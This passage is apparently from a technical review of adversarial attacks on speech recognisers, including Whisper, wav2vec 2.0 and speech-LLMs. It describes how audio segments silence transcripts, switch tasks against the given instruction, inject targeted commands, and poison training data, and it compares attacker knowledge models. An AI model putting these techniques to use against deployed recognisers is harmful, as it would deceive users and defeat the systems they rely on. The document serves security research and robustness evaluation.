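A has the lower loss but fails with a greedy decoder. It might succeed with beam search, which keeps "call" as an alternative and compares whole texts. The complete target has a probability of 0.39 under A, so a text that starts with the other word is more probable only if the rest of that text has a probability above 0.78.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran into something like this with Whisper. Carlini and Wagner's attack had trouble with it, and they noticed that the first token was particularly hard to push towards the target. They therefore gave it extra weight. With ℓᵢ for the loss on token i and L for the number of tokens, they minimised

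(1/(L + λ)) · [(1 + λ) · ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L]

plus the usual penalty on the size of δ. Setting λ = 1, which counts the first token twice, worked well. They don't say why the first token is so stubborn. A plausible reason is that the later tokens are easy to predict once the decoder has been given the beginning of the sentence, while the first depends almost entirely on the audio. They also checked at every step whether Whisper actually transcribed the target, and tightened the limit on δ only when it did.

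### One perturbation against three decoders

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the best direct comparison of decoders. Lu and colleagues trained an LAS, an RNN-T and a CTC recogniser, all with the same Conformer encoder design, on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They then looked for a single four-second perturbation that would make a model output the same target text for any recording. They either mixed the perturbation into the start of the speech or played it before the speech began. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. The table gives success rates on the 2,620 recordings of clean test speech.

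| Target | Perturbation | LAS | RNN-T | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | added | 99.35% | 14.66% | 3.28% |
| Nothing | before the speech | 99.54% | 41.18% | 1.26% |
| "thank you" | added | 98.74% | 1.85% | 0.00% |
| "thank you" | before the speech | 99.92% | 35.65% | 0.00% |

LAS failed in the way its design suggests. Lu and colleagues plot an example in which the attention stays on the beginning of the recording and the decoder outputs the target and the end symbol without using the remaining frames. Even without an attack, adding four seconds of silence before each recording raised LAS's word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9%, while CTC's stayed at 3.6%.

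With the transducer, the perturbation added to the speech worked mainly on recordings shorter than four seconds. On longer ones, the speech continued after the perturbation ended, and the model transcribed the rest. A perturbation placed before the speech worked about equally well at all lengths. Lu and colleagues suggest that this perturbation puts the recurrent decoder into a bad state from which it does not recover, but they did not test this directly.

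They attribute CTC's resistance to its treatment of frames as independent, which is probably part of the answer. CTC has no end symbol, so it outputs nothing only if the blank is the most likely symbol in every frame of the speech. But the perturbation can influence every frame's features through the Conformer encoder, so independent outputs don't guarantee that an attack will fail.

Lu and colleagues did not aim for subtle perturbations and allowed them the full range of 16-bit audio. Those added to the speech for RNN-T and CTC peaked 6 dB above it, or at twice its amplitude. When the samples were limited to about a sixteenth of the full range, the success rate for silencing RNN-T with a perturbation before the speech fell from 41% to 3%. Success also depended on the target text. The attack on LAS produced "to be or not to be" on 67% of the recordings, the same line extended with "that is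 the question" on under 2%, and a long sentence about Sisyphus on none.

Lu and colleagues conclude that LAS is the most vulnerable of the three models and that CTC is robust, but their results support this only for attacks with a chosen target. When they searched for a single perturbation that would cause any errors, the order reversed, with word error rates on clean speech of 76.0% for LAS, 87.5% for RNN-T and 106.1% for CTC.

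The order also changes when the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each recording. Olivier and Raj found LAS models harder to attack than CTC models, with both the targeted attack and PGD. Their comparison is unusually well controlled because each CTC model was the encoder of the corresponding LAS model, with the attention decoder removed. They suspect that the deeper LAS models only make the gradient less useful, so that they are harder to optimise against but no safer. An architecture that resists one attack can therefore be the weakest against another, so the table does not show that CTC is robust in general.

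### Self-supervised encoders

Transcribed speech is expensive, so wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are pretrained on recordings without transcripts, which are plentiful. In wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer learns to identify the correct representation of a hidden stretch of audio among several wrong ones. HuBERT instead predicts which cluster of similar sounds each hidden frame belongs to. Developers then add a small output layer and fine-tune the model on transcribed speech, usually with CTC, so the loss functions used to attack DeepSpeech still apply.

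The pretrained encoder gives an attacker a further option, because it can be attacked before anyone has taught it to transcribe. Olivier and Raj looked for a small δ that maximises

‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖₂²

where c(x) is the encoder's representation of the recording. This requires neither a transcript nor the fine-tuned recogniser. They computed the perturbations on the pretrained base version of wav2vec 2.0 and then tested recognisers that developers had fine-tuned from it. At 30 dB, the word error rate of the one fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech rose from 3.5% to 48.8%. A company that fine-tunes a public encoder and keeps the result secret has still published much of what this attacker needs.

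Attackers who have access to the complete recogniser do better. The targeted attack in the architecture comparison succeeded on every recording against all three wav2vec 2.0 recognisers, at average ratios of 32 to 35 dB. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) generated adversarial examples using three pretrained models together and measured success by word. At 30 dB, the targeted success rates were 88.0% for wav2vec 2.0 Large, 87.2% for HuBERT Large and 63.4% for Data2Vec, a smaller model. Some of the examples also worked on pretrained models that were not used to generate them.

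Random noise has much less effect on these encoders. In *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021), Gaussian noise changed the word error rate by 0.48% for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.05% for HuBERT. More recently, the attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 Large from about 2% to 35.6% at 20 dB, although the attacker heard only the beginning of each sentence.

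### Whisper under noise and under attack

OpenAI trained Whisper on roughly 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from many sources. It is an encoder-decoder Transformer, released in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, with English-only versions of all but the largest. Whisper works well on noisy and unfamiliar recordings, which gave researchers reason to hope that it would also resist attacks.

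Olivier and Raj tested Whisper on LibriSpeech in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. The largest model's word error rate rose from 1.6% to 32.6% with white noise as powerful as the speech, and to 34.1% with a PGD perturbation at 40 dB, which has a ten-thousandth of the speech's power.

They also attacked a Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on LibriSpeech. It has 165 million parameters, compared with 244 million for Whisper small.

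| Recogniser | No attack | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small, English-only | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |

The two Whisper models led by 43 and 37 percentage points under white noise, but by only 9 and 2 points under attack. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training brought no improvement against untargeted attacks. The results roughly support this for models of this size. The larger Whisper models resisted attacks better, but there was no equally large model with different training to compare them with.

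The targeted attack tried to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". It took about 25 minutes per recording on the medium model, so Olivier and Raj used only 17 recordings, and each one changes a model's success rate by about 6 percentage points. Four model sizes come in both English-only and multilingual versions. Across these sizes, the attack succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the English-only models and 47 of 68 on the multilingual ones. Multilingual training may help, as they suggest, but so few recordings are weak evidence. They also say that a success requires a ratio above 30 dB, but the successful examples on the multilingual medium and large models average 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so some of them must have fallen below that threshold.

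Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detector, which runs when the user doesn't specify a language and passes its result to the decoder as a token. Olivier and Raj attacked only this detector, with 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB, and caused the medium model to misclassify recordings in seven languages as English, Tagalog or Serbian. The word error rate exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, and the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true and the false language. The error rate rose less for English and Italian, by 16 to 60 points. Specifying the language in advance would presumably defeat this attack, since the detector would not be used.

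### Silencing the transcript

Whisper's decoder starts from a short prompt of special tokens, which mark the start of the transcript, the language and the task. It stops when it outputs another special token, which marks the end of the text. None of these corresponds to a sound that people make. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, asked whether a sound could nonetheless trigger the end token. They looked for a short segment a to place before any recording x, so as to maximise

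Π P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ x, prompt), multiplied over all training recordings

where ⊕ joins the two pieces of audio. If the end token comes first, the transcript is empty.

This goal suits an attention decoder particularly well. The target is a single token at the start of the output, so the attacker never has to supply earlier target text. The attacker therefore optimises almost exactly the condition that applies in use.

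Raina and colleagues used full access to the weights of eight Whisper models to learn a separate 0.64-second audio segment for each. They limited each segment's amplitude to keep it quieter than normal speech. On 2,939 unseen LibriSpeech recordings, the segments silenced between 97.8% of recordings (multilingual medium) and 99.7% (English-only tiny), while random segments had no effect. The learned segments also silenced more than 92% of the recordings in three other collections, which included TED talks and BBC programmes.

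The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, the failures averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the successes, and the attack still cut their transcripts to 25 words, almost entirely by deletion. Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first output token was to each part of the audio. When the attack on the tiny model worked, the gradient was 835 for the attack segment and 4.8 for the speech, compared with 101 and 192 when it failed. As with LAS, a successful attack made the start of the audio dominate the output.

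Raina and colleagues describe the segment as an acoustic version of the end token, but their translation test suggests a narrower description. When they set Whisper to translate French, German, Russian or Korean speech into English, the segments learned for transcription still silenced at least 94% of recordings on the tiny model, but only 10% to 51% on the medium one. An acoustic end token should have worked for both tasks. At least on larger models, the segment's effect seems to depend on the prompt and perhaps also on the language of the speech.

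Later work repeated the basic result on small models. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the silencing attack raised Whisper small's word error rate to 99.52% but had almost no effect on versions trained to resist attacks. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that segments for the English-only tiny and small models still worked when they were about a quarter as loud and somewhat shorter.

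Wong and Shen also relaxed the goal, rewarding the end token at any of the first few positions instead of only the first, which gives the decoder several chances to stop. The relaxed attack emptied more transcripts than the strict one on the tiny model (97.9% against 80.4%) but far fewer on the small model (22.5% against 94.8%). They call the evidence for the relaxed goal promising, but concede that the optimisation for the small model did not converge and that they ran most experiments only once. Another of their tables lists the small model with 99.5% empty transcripts and an average length of 123, which cannot both be right.

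### Switching the task

An attacker can also try to override Whisper's task token, which the deployer sets to make the model either transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) looked for an audio segment that makes Whisper translate even when the prompt specifies transcription. They ran Whisper in translation mode on each training recording, then chose the segment to maximise the probability of those translations in transcription mode.

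Earlier targeted attacks aimed at a fixed text t. Here the target is different for every recording, and the output may be a good translation that is wrong only because the user asked for something else.

Raina and Gales tested three segments on the medium model with French speech. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words and phrases in the output match a reference translation.

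| Setting | Output in English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, no attack | 0.0% | 0.4 |
| Transcription, weak attack (0.64 s) | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcription, medium attack (0.64 s, ten times the amplitude limit) | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcription, strong attack (5.12 s, a hundred times the amplitude limit) | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translation, no attack | 100% | 17.4 |

The percentages are average probabilities from a language detector, but they are close to the share of recordings with English output, because nearly every output was either clearly English or clearly not. A stronger segment therefore switched more recordings to English rather than adding more English to each output. The strong attack is not quiet, since Whisper normally receives samples between −1 and 1 and a limit of 2.0 hardly restricts the segment.

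The strong attack also produced English for German, Russian and Korean speech, with average probabilities above 95%, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. For German, BLEU fell from 18.9 to 13.0. Inserted words caused much of the damage. In 167 of the Russian recordings, the output began with "however, it is clear that", which appeared in only one translation without the attack. Free decoding can depart from the attacker's objective in this way too, because the optimisation scored each token of the translation after the correct preceding tokens and never covered what Whisper would do after generating a different opening. Whisper usually went on to translate the sentence anyway.

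### Recognisers with a language model as decoder

Some newer recognisers pass the output of a speech encoder to a general language model, which follows a written instruction such as "Transcribe the speech." In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried both silencing and task switching on two of these recognisers. Qwen2-Audio combines Whisper's large encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model, and Granite-Speech combines a Conformer encoder with an 8-billion-parameter language model. As in the work on Whisper, the attacker needed the model's weights to learn the adversarial audio segment, but could then use it just by playing it before the speech.

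The table shows the share of LibriSpeech recordings that each segment silenced.

| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

The length that had been enough to silence Whisper almost never silenced these models, although it raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.6% to 22.1% with greedy decoding. Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' size, about nine times that of Whisper medium. Size may be the reason, but the models also differ from Whisper in design and training, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

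The attack's success on Granite-Speech depended heavily on the decoder. Greedy decoding stops as soon as the end token is the most probable. Beam search also follows other openings, and the default settings favoured longer texts, so a longer transcript could score higher than an empty one. Some of the recordings that the attack failed to silence were transcribed as invented or repeated phrases. A success rate for this attack therefore applies to a model with a particular decoder, and changing one setting can halve it.

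The written instruction offered little protection. A segment learned with the instruction to transcribe also silenced 99.7% of the LibriSpeech recordings when the instruction was to translate into French. Ma and colleagues then reversed the task switch that had worked on Whisper, making Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when told to translate it. The attack changed the output from about 81% French to 96% English, with a word error rate of 6.3%, close to the 5.2% that the model achieved when asked to transcribe.

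An attack on the encoder can also degrade the transcript without any such goal. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that adversarial noise from a laptop harmed the transcription of a bystander's speech recorded on a phone more than random background noise did.

Ma and colleagues also trained a segment to silence selectively, producing the end token for women's voices and the normal transcript for men's. On Qwen2-Audio it silenced 92.2% of the women's recordings and 14.7% of the men's. A segment trained to silence men instead silenced 71.2% of their recordings and left most of the women's transcripts intact, with a word error rate of 6.6% compared with 4.5% before. Selecting by language worked better for English and Chinese. One segment silenced 92.6% of the Chinese recordings and none of the English ones, although it raised the English error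 rate from 5.6% to 14.9%. The segment is the same sound every time, so the selection has to come from the model. Qwen2-Audio can identify a speaker's gender with 92.7% accuracy when asked, and under the attack on women's voices it transcribed more of the speech when it was more confident that the voice was male.

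## What the attacker knows about the model

Raina and colleagues needed Whisper's weights to find a sound that makes it transcribe nothing. OpenAI publishes those weights, but Amazon does not publish Alexa's, and someone who wants to evade telephone surveillance may not even know who built the recogniser. Researchers label these situations on a scale from white-box to no-box, but they define the labels differently, so an attack that one survey calls grey-box can be black-box in another.

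### Labels by component

Abdullah and colleagues define the labels by which parts of the recogniser the attacker knows. They group the parts into five categories:

- Task: the problem that the model solves and the data it learned from.
- Preprocessing: the algorithms and parameters for resampling, noise reduction and filtering.
- Feature extraction: the method that turns each frame into features.
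- Inference: the model's type, architecture, number of layers and weights.
- Decoding: the algorithm that produces the text, such as beam search, and its parameters.

| Label | Task | Preprocessing | Feature extraction | Inference | Decoding | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known | known | DeepSpeech 2, Kaldi |
| Grey-box | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | Microsoft Azure's speaker recognition |
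| Black-box | known | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Google's speech service, Alexa, Siri |
| No-box | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | a telephone surveillance system |

For simplicity, anyone who knows one item in a category counts in the table as knowing the whole category. An attacker who has read that a product uses a Conformer therefore counts as knowing its weights, although the attacker could not compute a gradient without actually having them. Someone who knows that a recogniser transcribes English counts as knowing its training data.

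Black-box and no-box attacks also differ more in the attacker's access to the system than in the attacker's knowledge. In the surveillance example, the caller knows the task, which is to capture and transcribe her calls, but she cannot send the system a test recording and look at the transcript.

Zhan and colleagues use only two labels. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure, parameters and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internal structure but can send queries and receive either the recognised text or confidence values for the most likely results. The surveillance caller fits neither label, because the black-box definition includes query access.

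Chen and colleagues classify attacks by how many of the system's modules the attacker knows. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows all of them, grey-box if some, and black-box if none. They count the air between loudspeaker and microphone as a module, so an attacker who has all of Kaldi's weights but plays a song in an unfamiliar room should strictly be grey-box. However, their table lists CommanderSong's over-the-air attack as white-box and has no grey-box entries. It lists a paper by Wu and colleagues as black-box, although the paper's title includes "semi-black-box". The text describes the two targets of an attack by Khare and colleagues as white-box systems, but the table lists the attack as black-box. Both descriptions are defensible, because anyone can download the recognisers but the attack doesn't use their internals.

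General definitions from machine learning don't settle the matter either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) puts the attacker's capabilities and knowledge under separate headings. In slides about the taxonomy, Vassilev, one of its authors, lists query access as a capability, along with control over the training set, the model or the source code. By this division, Zhan and colleagues' black-box attacker has a particular capability as well as a lack of knowledge.

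SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, a trade-press summary of an earlier edition of the guide, gives the example of a grey-box attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Abdullah and colleagues' table cannot represent this attacker because it puts architecture and parameters in the same category.

### An attack with two labels

In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attack DeepSpeech without using its weights. They argue that a real attacker would have only a public interface that returns text. But their attack uses the model's logits, the raw scores behind the probability of each character in each frame, to compute the CTC loss of the target. They also replace DeepSpeech's usual beam search, which keeps 500 candidates, with greedy decoding. A customer of a commercial service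 normally could not read the logits or change the decoding method.

Taori and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues all classify the attack as black-box. So does the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), because the attack uses no gradient information from the model. Abdullah and colleagues call it grey-box in both the text and the table of attacks in their survey, because the attacker needs the probability distribution, but elsewhere in the survey they list it as black-box.

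Their reason for calling Taori and colleagues' attack grey-box doesn't follow from their own definition, because they treat the form of the output as one of the attacker's capabilities and leave it out of the component table. A better reason would be that Taori and colleagues knew the model's symbols and frame structure, which they needed to compute the CTC loss, and chose the decoder. With either label, readers still have to find out separately that the attack needs scores for every frame, so it can't be used against most commercial services.

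### What the system returns and what a query costs

How much an attacker knows about a system does not determine how much access they have to it. Someone who has read a detailed technical description of a recogniser may have no account with the service that runs it, and a paying customer can send thousands of recordings to the model but may know nothing about it.

The form of the recogniser's output matters most. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use logits or probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which use only the transcript. Suppose a recogniser gives "lock" a probability of 90%, and a small change to the sound lowers this to 89%. An attacker who receives scores learns that the change helped, while one who receives only the transcript gets "lock" both times and cannot tell whether it did. Some services are in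 between and return a few of the most likely transcripts with a confidence value for each.

The number of queries an attacker can make is a separate limit. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, an attack with 15 queries costs 15 cents and one with 300,000 costs $3,000. Neither price would stop a determined attacker, but the second attack leaves 300,000 similar recordings in the provider's logs.

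### Estimating the gradient

An attacker who receives scores can approximate the gradient without the weights. Let L(x) be the loss computed from the scores for the recording x, and let eᵢ be a signal that is 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. For a small number h, the slope of the loss with respect to sample i is approximately

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

The attacker slightly changes one sample of the recording, sends the recording to the recogniser, and checks how much the loss has changed. Repeating this for every sample gives an estimate of the whole gradient, which the attacker can use in the same way as a gradient computed from the weights.

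Estimating a gradient from queries is difficult because audio contains so many samples. Taori and colleagues note that a five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second requires 80,000 queries for a single gradient. Carlini and Wagner's search took up to 5,000 steps, so estimating a full gradient at every step would take up to 400 million queries.

Taori and colleagues reduced the number of queries by estimating the slope for only 100 randomly chosen samples at each step. That is one in 800 of the samples in a five-second clip, so most of the gradient remains unknown. They therefore used the method only at the end of the search, when the transcript was within two character edits of the target and a few well-placed changes might be enough.

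### Genetic search

For the earlier part of the search, Taori and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. It starts with a population of copies of the original recording and repeats the following steps:

1. Send every candidate to the recogniser and score it by the CTC loss of the target.
2. Keep the best candidates as possible parents.
3. Make each new candidate by taking about half of its samples from one parent and the rest from another, with better-scoring parents more likely to be chosen.
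4. Add random noise to some of the samples.

The noise in the last step is the only source of new material. With too little of it, the candidates become nearly identical and the search gets stuck, and with too much, it destroys earlier progress. Taori and colleagues adjust the probability p of changing a sample after each generation:

p_new = α · p_old + β / |s − s_prev|

where s and s_prev are the best scores in the current and previous generations and α and β are constants. When the score barely changes, the fraction becomes large and the algorithm adds more noise. (If the score does not change at all, the formula divides by zero, so a program needs to set a maximum.)

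The test of the combined attack used 100 recordings from Common Voice, with two random common words as the target for each. After 3,000 generations, the model transcribed 35% of the recordings exactly as the target, and it had done so for 22% within 1,000. The final transcripts were on average 2.3 character edits away from the target.

Abdullah and colleagues' table has no query count for this attack, but they write that attacks of this kind need hundreds of thousands of queries for one recording. This is plausible because the final stage uses about 100 queries per generation. If the genetic stage uses a similar number, 3,000 generations would take about 300,000 queries.

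Zhan and colleagues' survey describes two related methods. Alzantot and colleagues applied a genetic algorithm to a model that recognises single words, and Du and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move through the space of possible sounds and the search keeps the best one found so far. The surveys disagree about what Alzantot and colleagues' attacker could observe. Abdullah and colleagues' table lists the system as returning only a label, whereas Zhan and colleagues say that the search ranked candidates by the scores the system returned for its top results. Both surveys call the attack black-box, despite this large difference in access.

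### Searching with the transcript alone

If the system returns only text, an estimated gradient is usually zero, because a tiny change to one sample doesn't change the transcript. The attacker can instead start with a sound that the recogniser already transcribes as the target and gradually make it more like the harmless recording, keeping each change only if the transcript is still the target. This search needs only a yes or no from each check, although that gives the attacker very little information.

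Zheng and colleagues attacked commercial speech platforms in 2021 using what they describe in their paper's title as "minimal information". According to Zhan and colleagues, the attack used cooperative co-evolution, which divides a large search problem into smaller parts and evolves them together. Zhan and colleagues don't give a query count for this attack, but they say that evolutionary attacks in general still need many queries.

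Aravindhan and colleagues took a different approach and turned the transcript into a score. An embedding model converts a text into a vector that roughly represents its meaning. They compute the cosine similarity S between the vector for the correct transcript and the vector for the recogniser's output. For a randomly chosen coordinate i of the input, they then estimate the slope as

gᵢ ≈ (S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ)) / (2h)

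and change the input so as to lower the similarity. They describe this as a forward difference, but it is the symmetric version, which needs two queries per coordinate.

The embedding lets the attacker compare two different wrong transcripts, but the slope is still zero whenever both queries return the same text, so the attacker learns only from changes large enough to alter the words. This may partly explain why the perturbations were so loud. Aravindhan and colleagues report a word error rate of 50% at signal-to-noise ratios of 1.5 to 4 dB, and at 3 dB the speech has only twice the power of the perturbation. In one of their examples, Whisper transcribed "A great saint saint francis xavier" as "Great to speak from xavier".

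In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise as powerful as the speech also raised the error rate of small Whisper models to about 50%. Much of the effect that Aravindhan and colleagues found could therefore come from loudness alone, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different model sizes and their noise levels differ by a few decibels.

### Kenansville and the weak parts of speech

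Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, avoided the large search. Their attack is named after a small town in Florida because a recogniser transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville". They designed it for a dissident who wants to prevent a government from automatically transcribing her phone calls. She knows nothing about the recogniser, has limited computing power and little time, and any wrong transcript will do.

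The attack is based on the hypothesis that recognisers rely on parts of speech that people do not need. It first breaks the recording into components, for example with the discrete Fourier transform. It then removes every component weaker than a threshold θ:

X̃[k] = X[k] if |X[k]| ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The inverse transform turns the remaining components back into sound. In the notation used for other attacks, δ is the removed part of the recording with its sign reversed. A second version of the attack replaces the Fourier transform with singular spectrum analysis, which derives its components from the recording itself.

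Feature extraction probably makes this attack easier. Each feature is the natural logarithm of the energy in a frequency band, so cutting that energy to a hundredth lowers the feature by 4.6 whether the band was loud or barely audible. A listener would notice the cut in a loud band but might miss it in a quiet one.

The attacker now only has to find the threshold θ. If the transcript is still correct, the attacker raises θ to remove more of the sound, and if it is wrong, lowers θ to restore some. Each query can halve the remaining range. A one-second word at 16,000 samples a second has 16,000 Fourier coefficients, and since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, about 14 queries are enough to decide how many to remove. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues stopped after at most 15 queries. The search assumes that removing more components never makes a wrong transcript correct again, so it may miss the smallest change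 that works.

The researchers tested the attack on two Google models, Facebook's Wit service, DeepSpeech and Sphinx, using recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. Every version of the attack eventually reached a success rate of at least 85% on every model while the words remained comprehensible. The researchers counted words as comprehensible if they were no more distorted than a standard mobile phone codec makes them on average. Google's model for telephone speech was more resistant than its general model, which the researchers attribute to training on noisy calls. Sphinx, the oldest design, was more resistant than DeepSpeech.

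In a further test they altered single phonemes, which lasted 31 milliseconds on average, and found that changes to vowels caused the most errors.

The attack needs few queries mainly because its goal is modest. Any transcription error counts as a success, and the attacker adjusts only a single threshold, which controls how much sound to remove. The method cannot steer the transcript towards a chosen sentence. Abdullah and colleagues say in their survey that signal-processing attacks can guarantee success on any recording, but that includes success by setting the threshold high enough to remove all the speech.

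This attack is also labelled inconsistently. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues call it black-box, while the survey, which has the same lead researcher, calls it no-box and lists it as needing 15 queries. In the experiments, the attacker does query the target. The dissident most likely can't, as the researchers acknowledge. She would have to send the 15 queries to another recogniser, prepare her audio on that one, and hope that the audio also works on the government's. The researchers estimated how often the audio would transfer from the amount of distortion, counting an altered word as transferable if its distortion was at least the average needed to fool the other model.

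An earlier signal-processing attack by some of the same researchers uses the phase that feature extraction discards. Zhan and colleagues describe four ways it alters a spoken command: inverting the signal in time, randomising the phase, adding high frequencies and speeding up the speech. Reversing a frame in time leaves the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient unchanged, so a recogniser that uses only magnitudes computes the same features for that frame, while a person hears something quite different. Abdullah and colleagues' table lists ten queries for the attack and 12 systems that it fooled. Unlike Kenansville, it makes a recogniser carry out a command chosen by the attacker, but listeners hear obvious noise.

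### An open model inside a closed product

Suppose a company sells a meeting-transcription service that runs Whisper but does not publish the service's code. The attacker can download Whisper's weights and knows how it computes features. The company may have fine-tuned the model, though, and the attacker doesn't know how the service detects speech, cleans the audio or configures the decoder.

In Abdullah and colleagues' table, this is a grey-box attack. By Zhan and colleagues' definitions, it is white-box with respect to the model and black-box with respect to the service. It is almost the opposite of the grey-box example in SC Media's summary, in which the attacker knows only the architecture. This attacker has the parameters but lacks information about everything around them. Calling both attacks grey-box hides their most important difference, which is that only this attacker can compute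 a gradient, using a model that may be nearly identical to the target.

An attacker who has downloaded a copy of the model can still misjudge an attack if they don't know which decoding method the target service uses. Beam search more than halved the success of one of Ma and colleagues' segments against Granite-Speech, so an attacker who tested that segment with greedy decoding would have greatly overestimated its effect on a service that used beam search.

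It also matters whether the attacker knows which model the system uses or is guessing. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek, a commercial recogniser, used a fine-tuned version of a Kaldi model, which would explain why some of CommanderSong's examples worked on it but failed on DeepSpeech. If so, CommanderSong was closer to a white-box attack than Yuan and colleagues could have known. A threat model can deal with such cases by stating what the attacker has downloaded, what the company has disclosed and what the attacker only assumes.

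### An attacker who can change the training data

The component table covers only what an attacker knows, so it leaves out attackers who can write to the training set. Someone who contributes recordings to a public speech collection might influence a future recogniser without knowing anything about its design. Conversely, an attacker may know every weight of a finished model without having had any part in its training. The list in Vassilev's slides is better here because it treats control over the training set as a capability.

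Aravindhan and colleagues tested poisoning on Whisper, wav2vec and DeepSpeech. They computed the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the audio and changed every sample by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. They tested the altered audio both as an ordinary evasion attack and as training data. The table shows some of their results, given as word error rates for Whisper and wav2vec and character error rates for DeepSpeech.

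| Model | ε | SNR | No attack | Altered input | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.001 | 34.8 dB | 5.7% | 7.2% | 30.5% |
| Whisper | 0.01 | 14.8 dB | 5.7% | 16.5% | 67.2% |
| wav2vec | 0.001 | 41.6 dB | 3.3% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| wav2vec | 0.01 | 21.6 dB | 3.3% | 4.6% | 20.0% |
| DeepSpeech | 0.001 | 41.6 dB | 4.5% | 10.8% | 94.4% |
| DeepSpeech | 0.01 | 21.6 dB | 4.5% | 18.4% | 98.2% |

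In each case, the perturbation did much more damage in the training data than in the input. The smaller perturbation hardly affected Whisper when added to the input, but raised the error rate to about five times its normal level when used to poison the training data.

The signal-to-noise ratios are uncertain because another table in the same paper lists a different ratio, 32.0 dB, for DeepSpeech at ε = 0.01, with the same error rate of 18.4%. The figures above are more likely to be correct, since a tenfold increase in ε should lower the ratio by 20 dB.

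Besides write access, this attacker needs the weights of some model to compute the gradient, and choosing the wrong model might weaken the attack. Even an attacker who knows everything about the current model does not know the weights that training on the poisoned data will produce. The attacker's influence also depends on what share of the training data they can alter, which ε does not measure. A person who adds a few recordings to a collection of thousands of hours has much less influence than an employee who can edit the whole collection.

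Poisoning that ruins a model is also easy to discover. A developer who tests DeepSpeech on clean speech and finds that 94% of the characters are wrong will not release it. Abdullah and colleagues mention a more worrying attack, which would leave the model accurate on ordinary speech and cause errors only on certain inputs. The results in *Decoding Deception* show that small changes to training audio can be harmful, but not that an attacker could cause this harm unnoticed.

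### Are white-box tests a worst case?

Half of the 18 attacks in Abdullah and colleagues' table are white-box. The usual justification is that full knowledge gives an attacker the greatest advantage, so a recogniser that withstands a white-box attack should also withstand attackers who know less. Developers have the weights of their own models and can run such tests easily. They also can't be sure that the weights will stay secret, or that nobody will guess which public model a product uses.

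This reasoning holds for the best possible attack, but a test can only try particular ones. If a white-box attack fails, the recogniser may be robust, or the gradient may have been hard to follow, as Olivier and Raj suspected of their deeper LAS models. Another method might still succeed, even one that does not use the weights. A white-box test therefore establishes only a minimum level of vulnerability.

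Abdullah and colleagues think white-box results exaggerate the danger to commercial systems. To attack Alexa or Siri this way, an attacker would need either the company's trade secrets or adversarial examples that transfer from another model, and they consider both unrealistic. They advise researchers to focus on defences against attacks that have worked in black-box settings. Their argument about trade secrets was stronger in 2020 than it is now that companies can build products on Whisper and other public models. It still applies to systems whose makers publish neither the weights nor the architecture. But according to SC Media's summary of NIST's guidance, even a closed system is not necessarily safe, because a black-box attacker has the same access as any member of the public.

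White-box tests can also understate a model's vulnerability. A test that only follows the acoustic model's gradient may miss weaknesses in feature extraction, which the Kenansville attack exploited with 15 queries and no access to the model's weights. A developer whose model resists gradient attacks would still need to test it against attacks that use simple signal processing.

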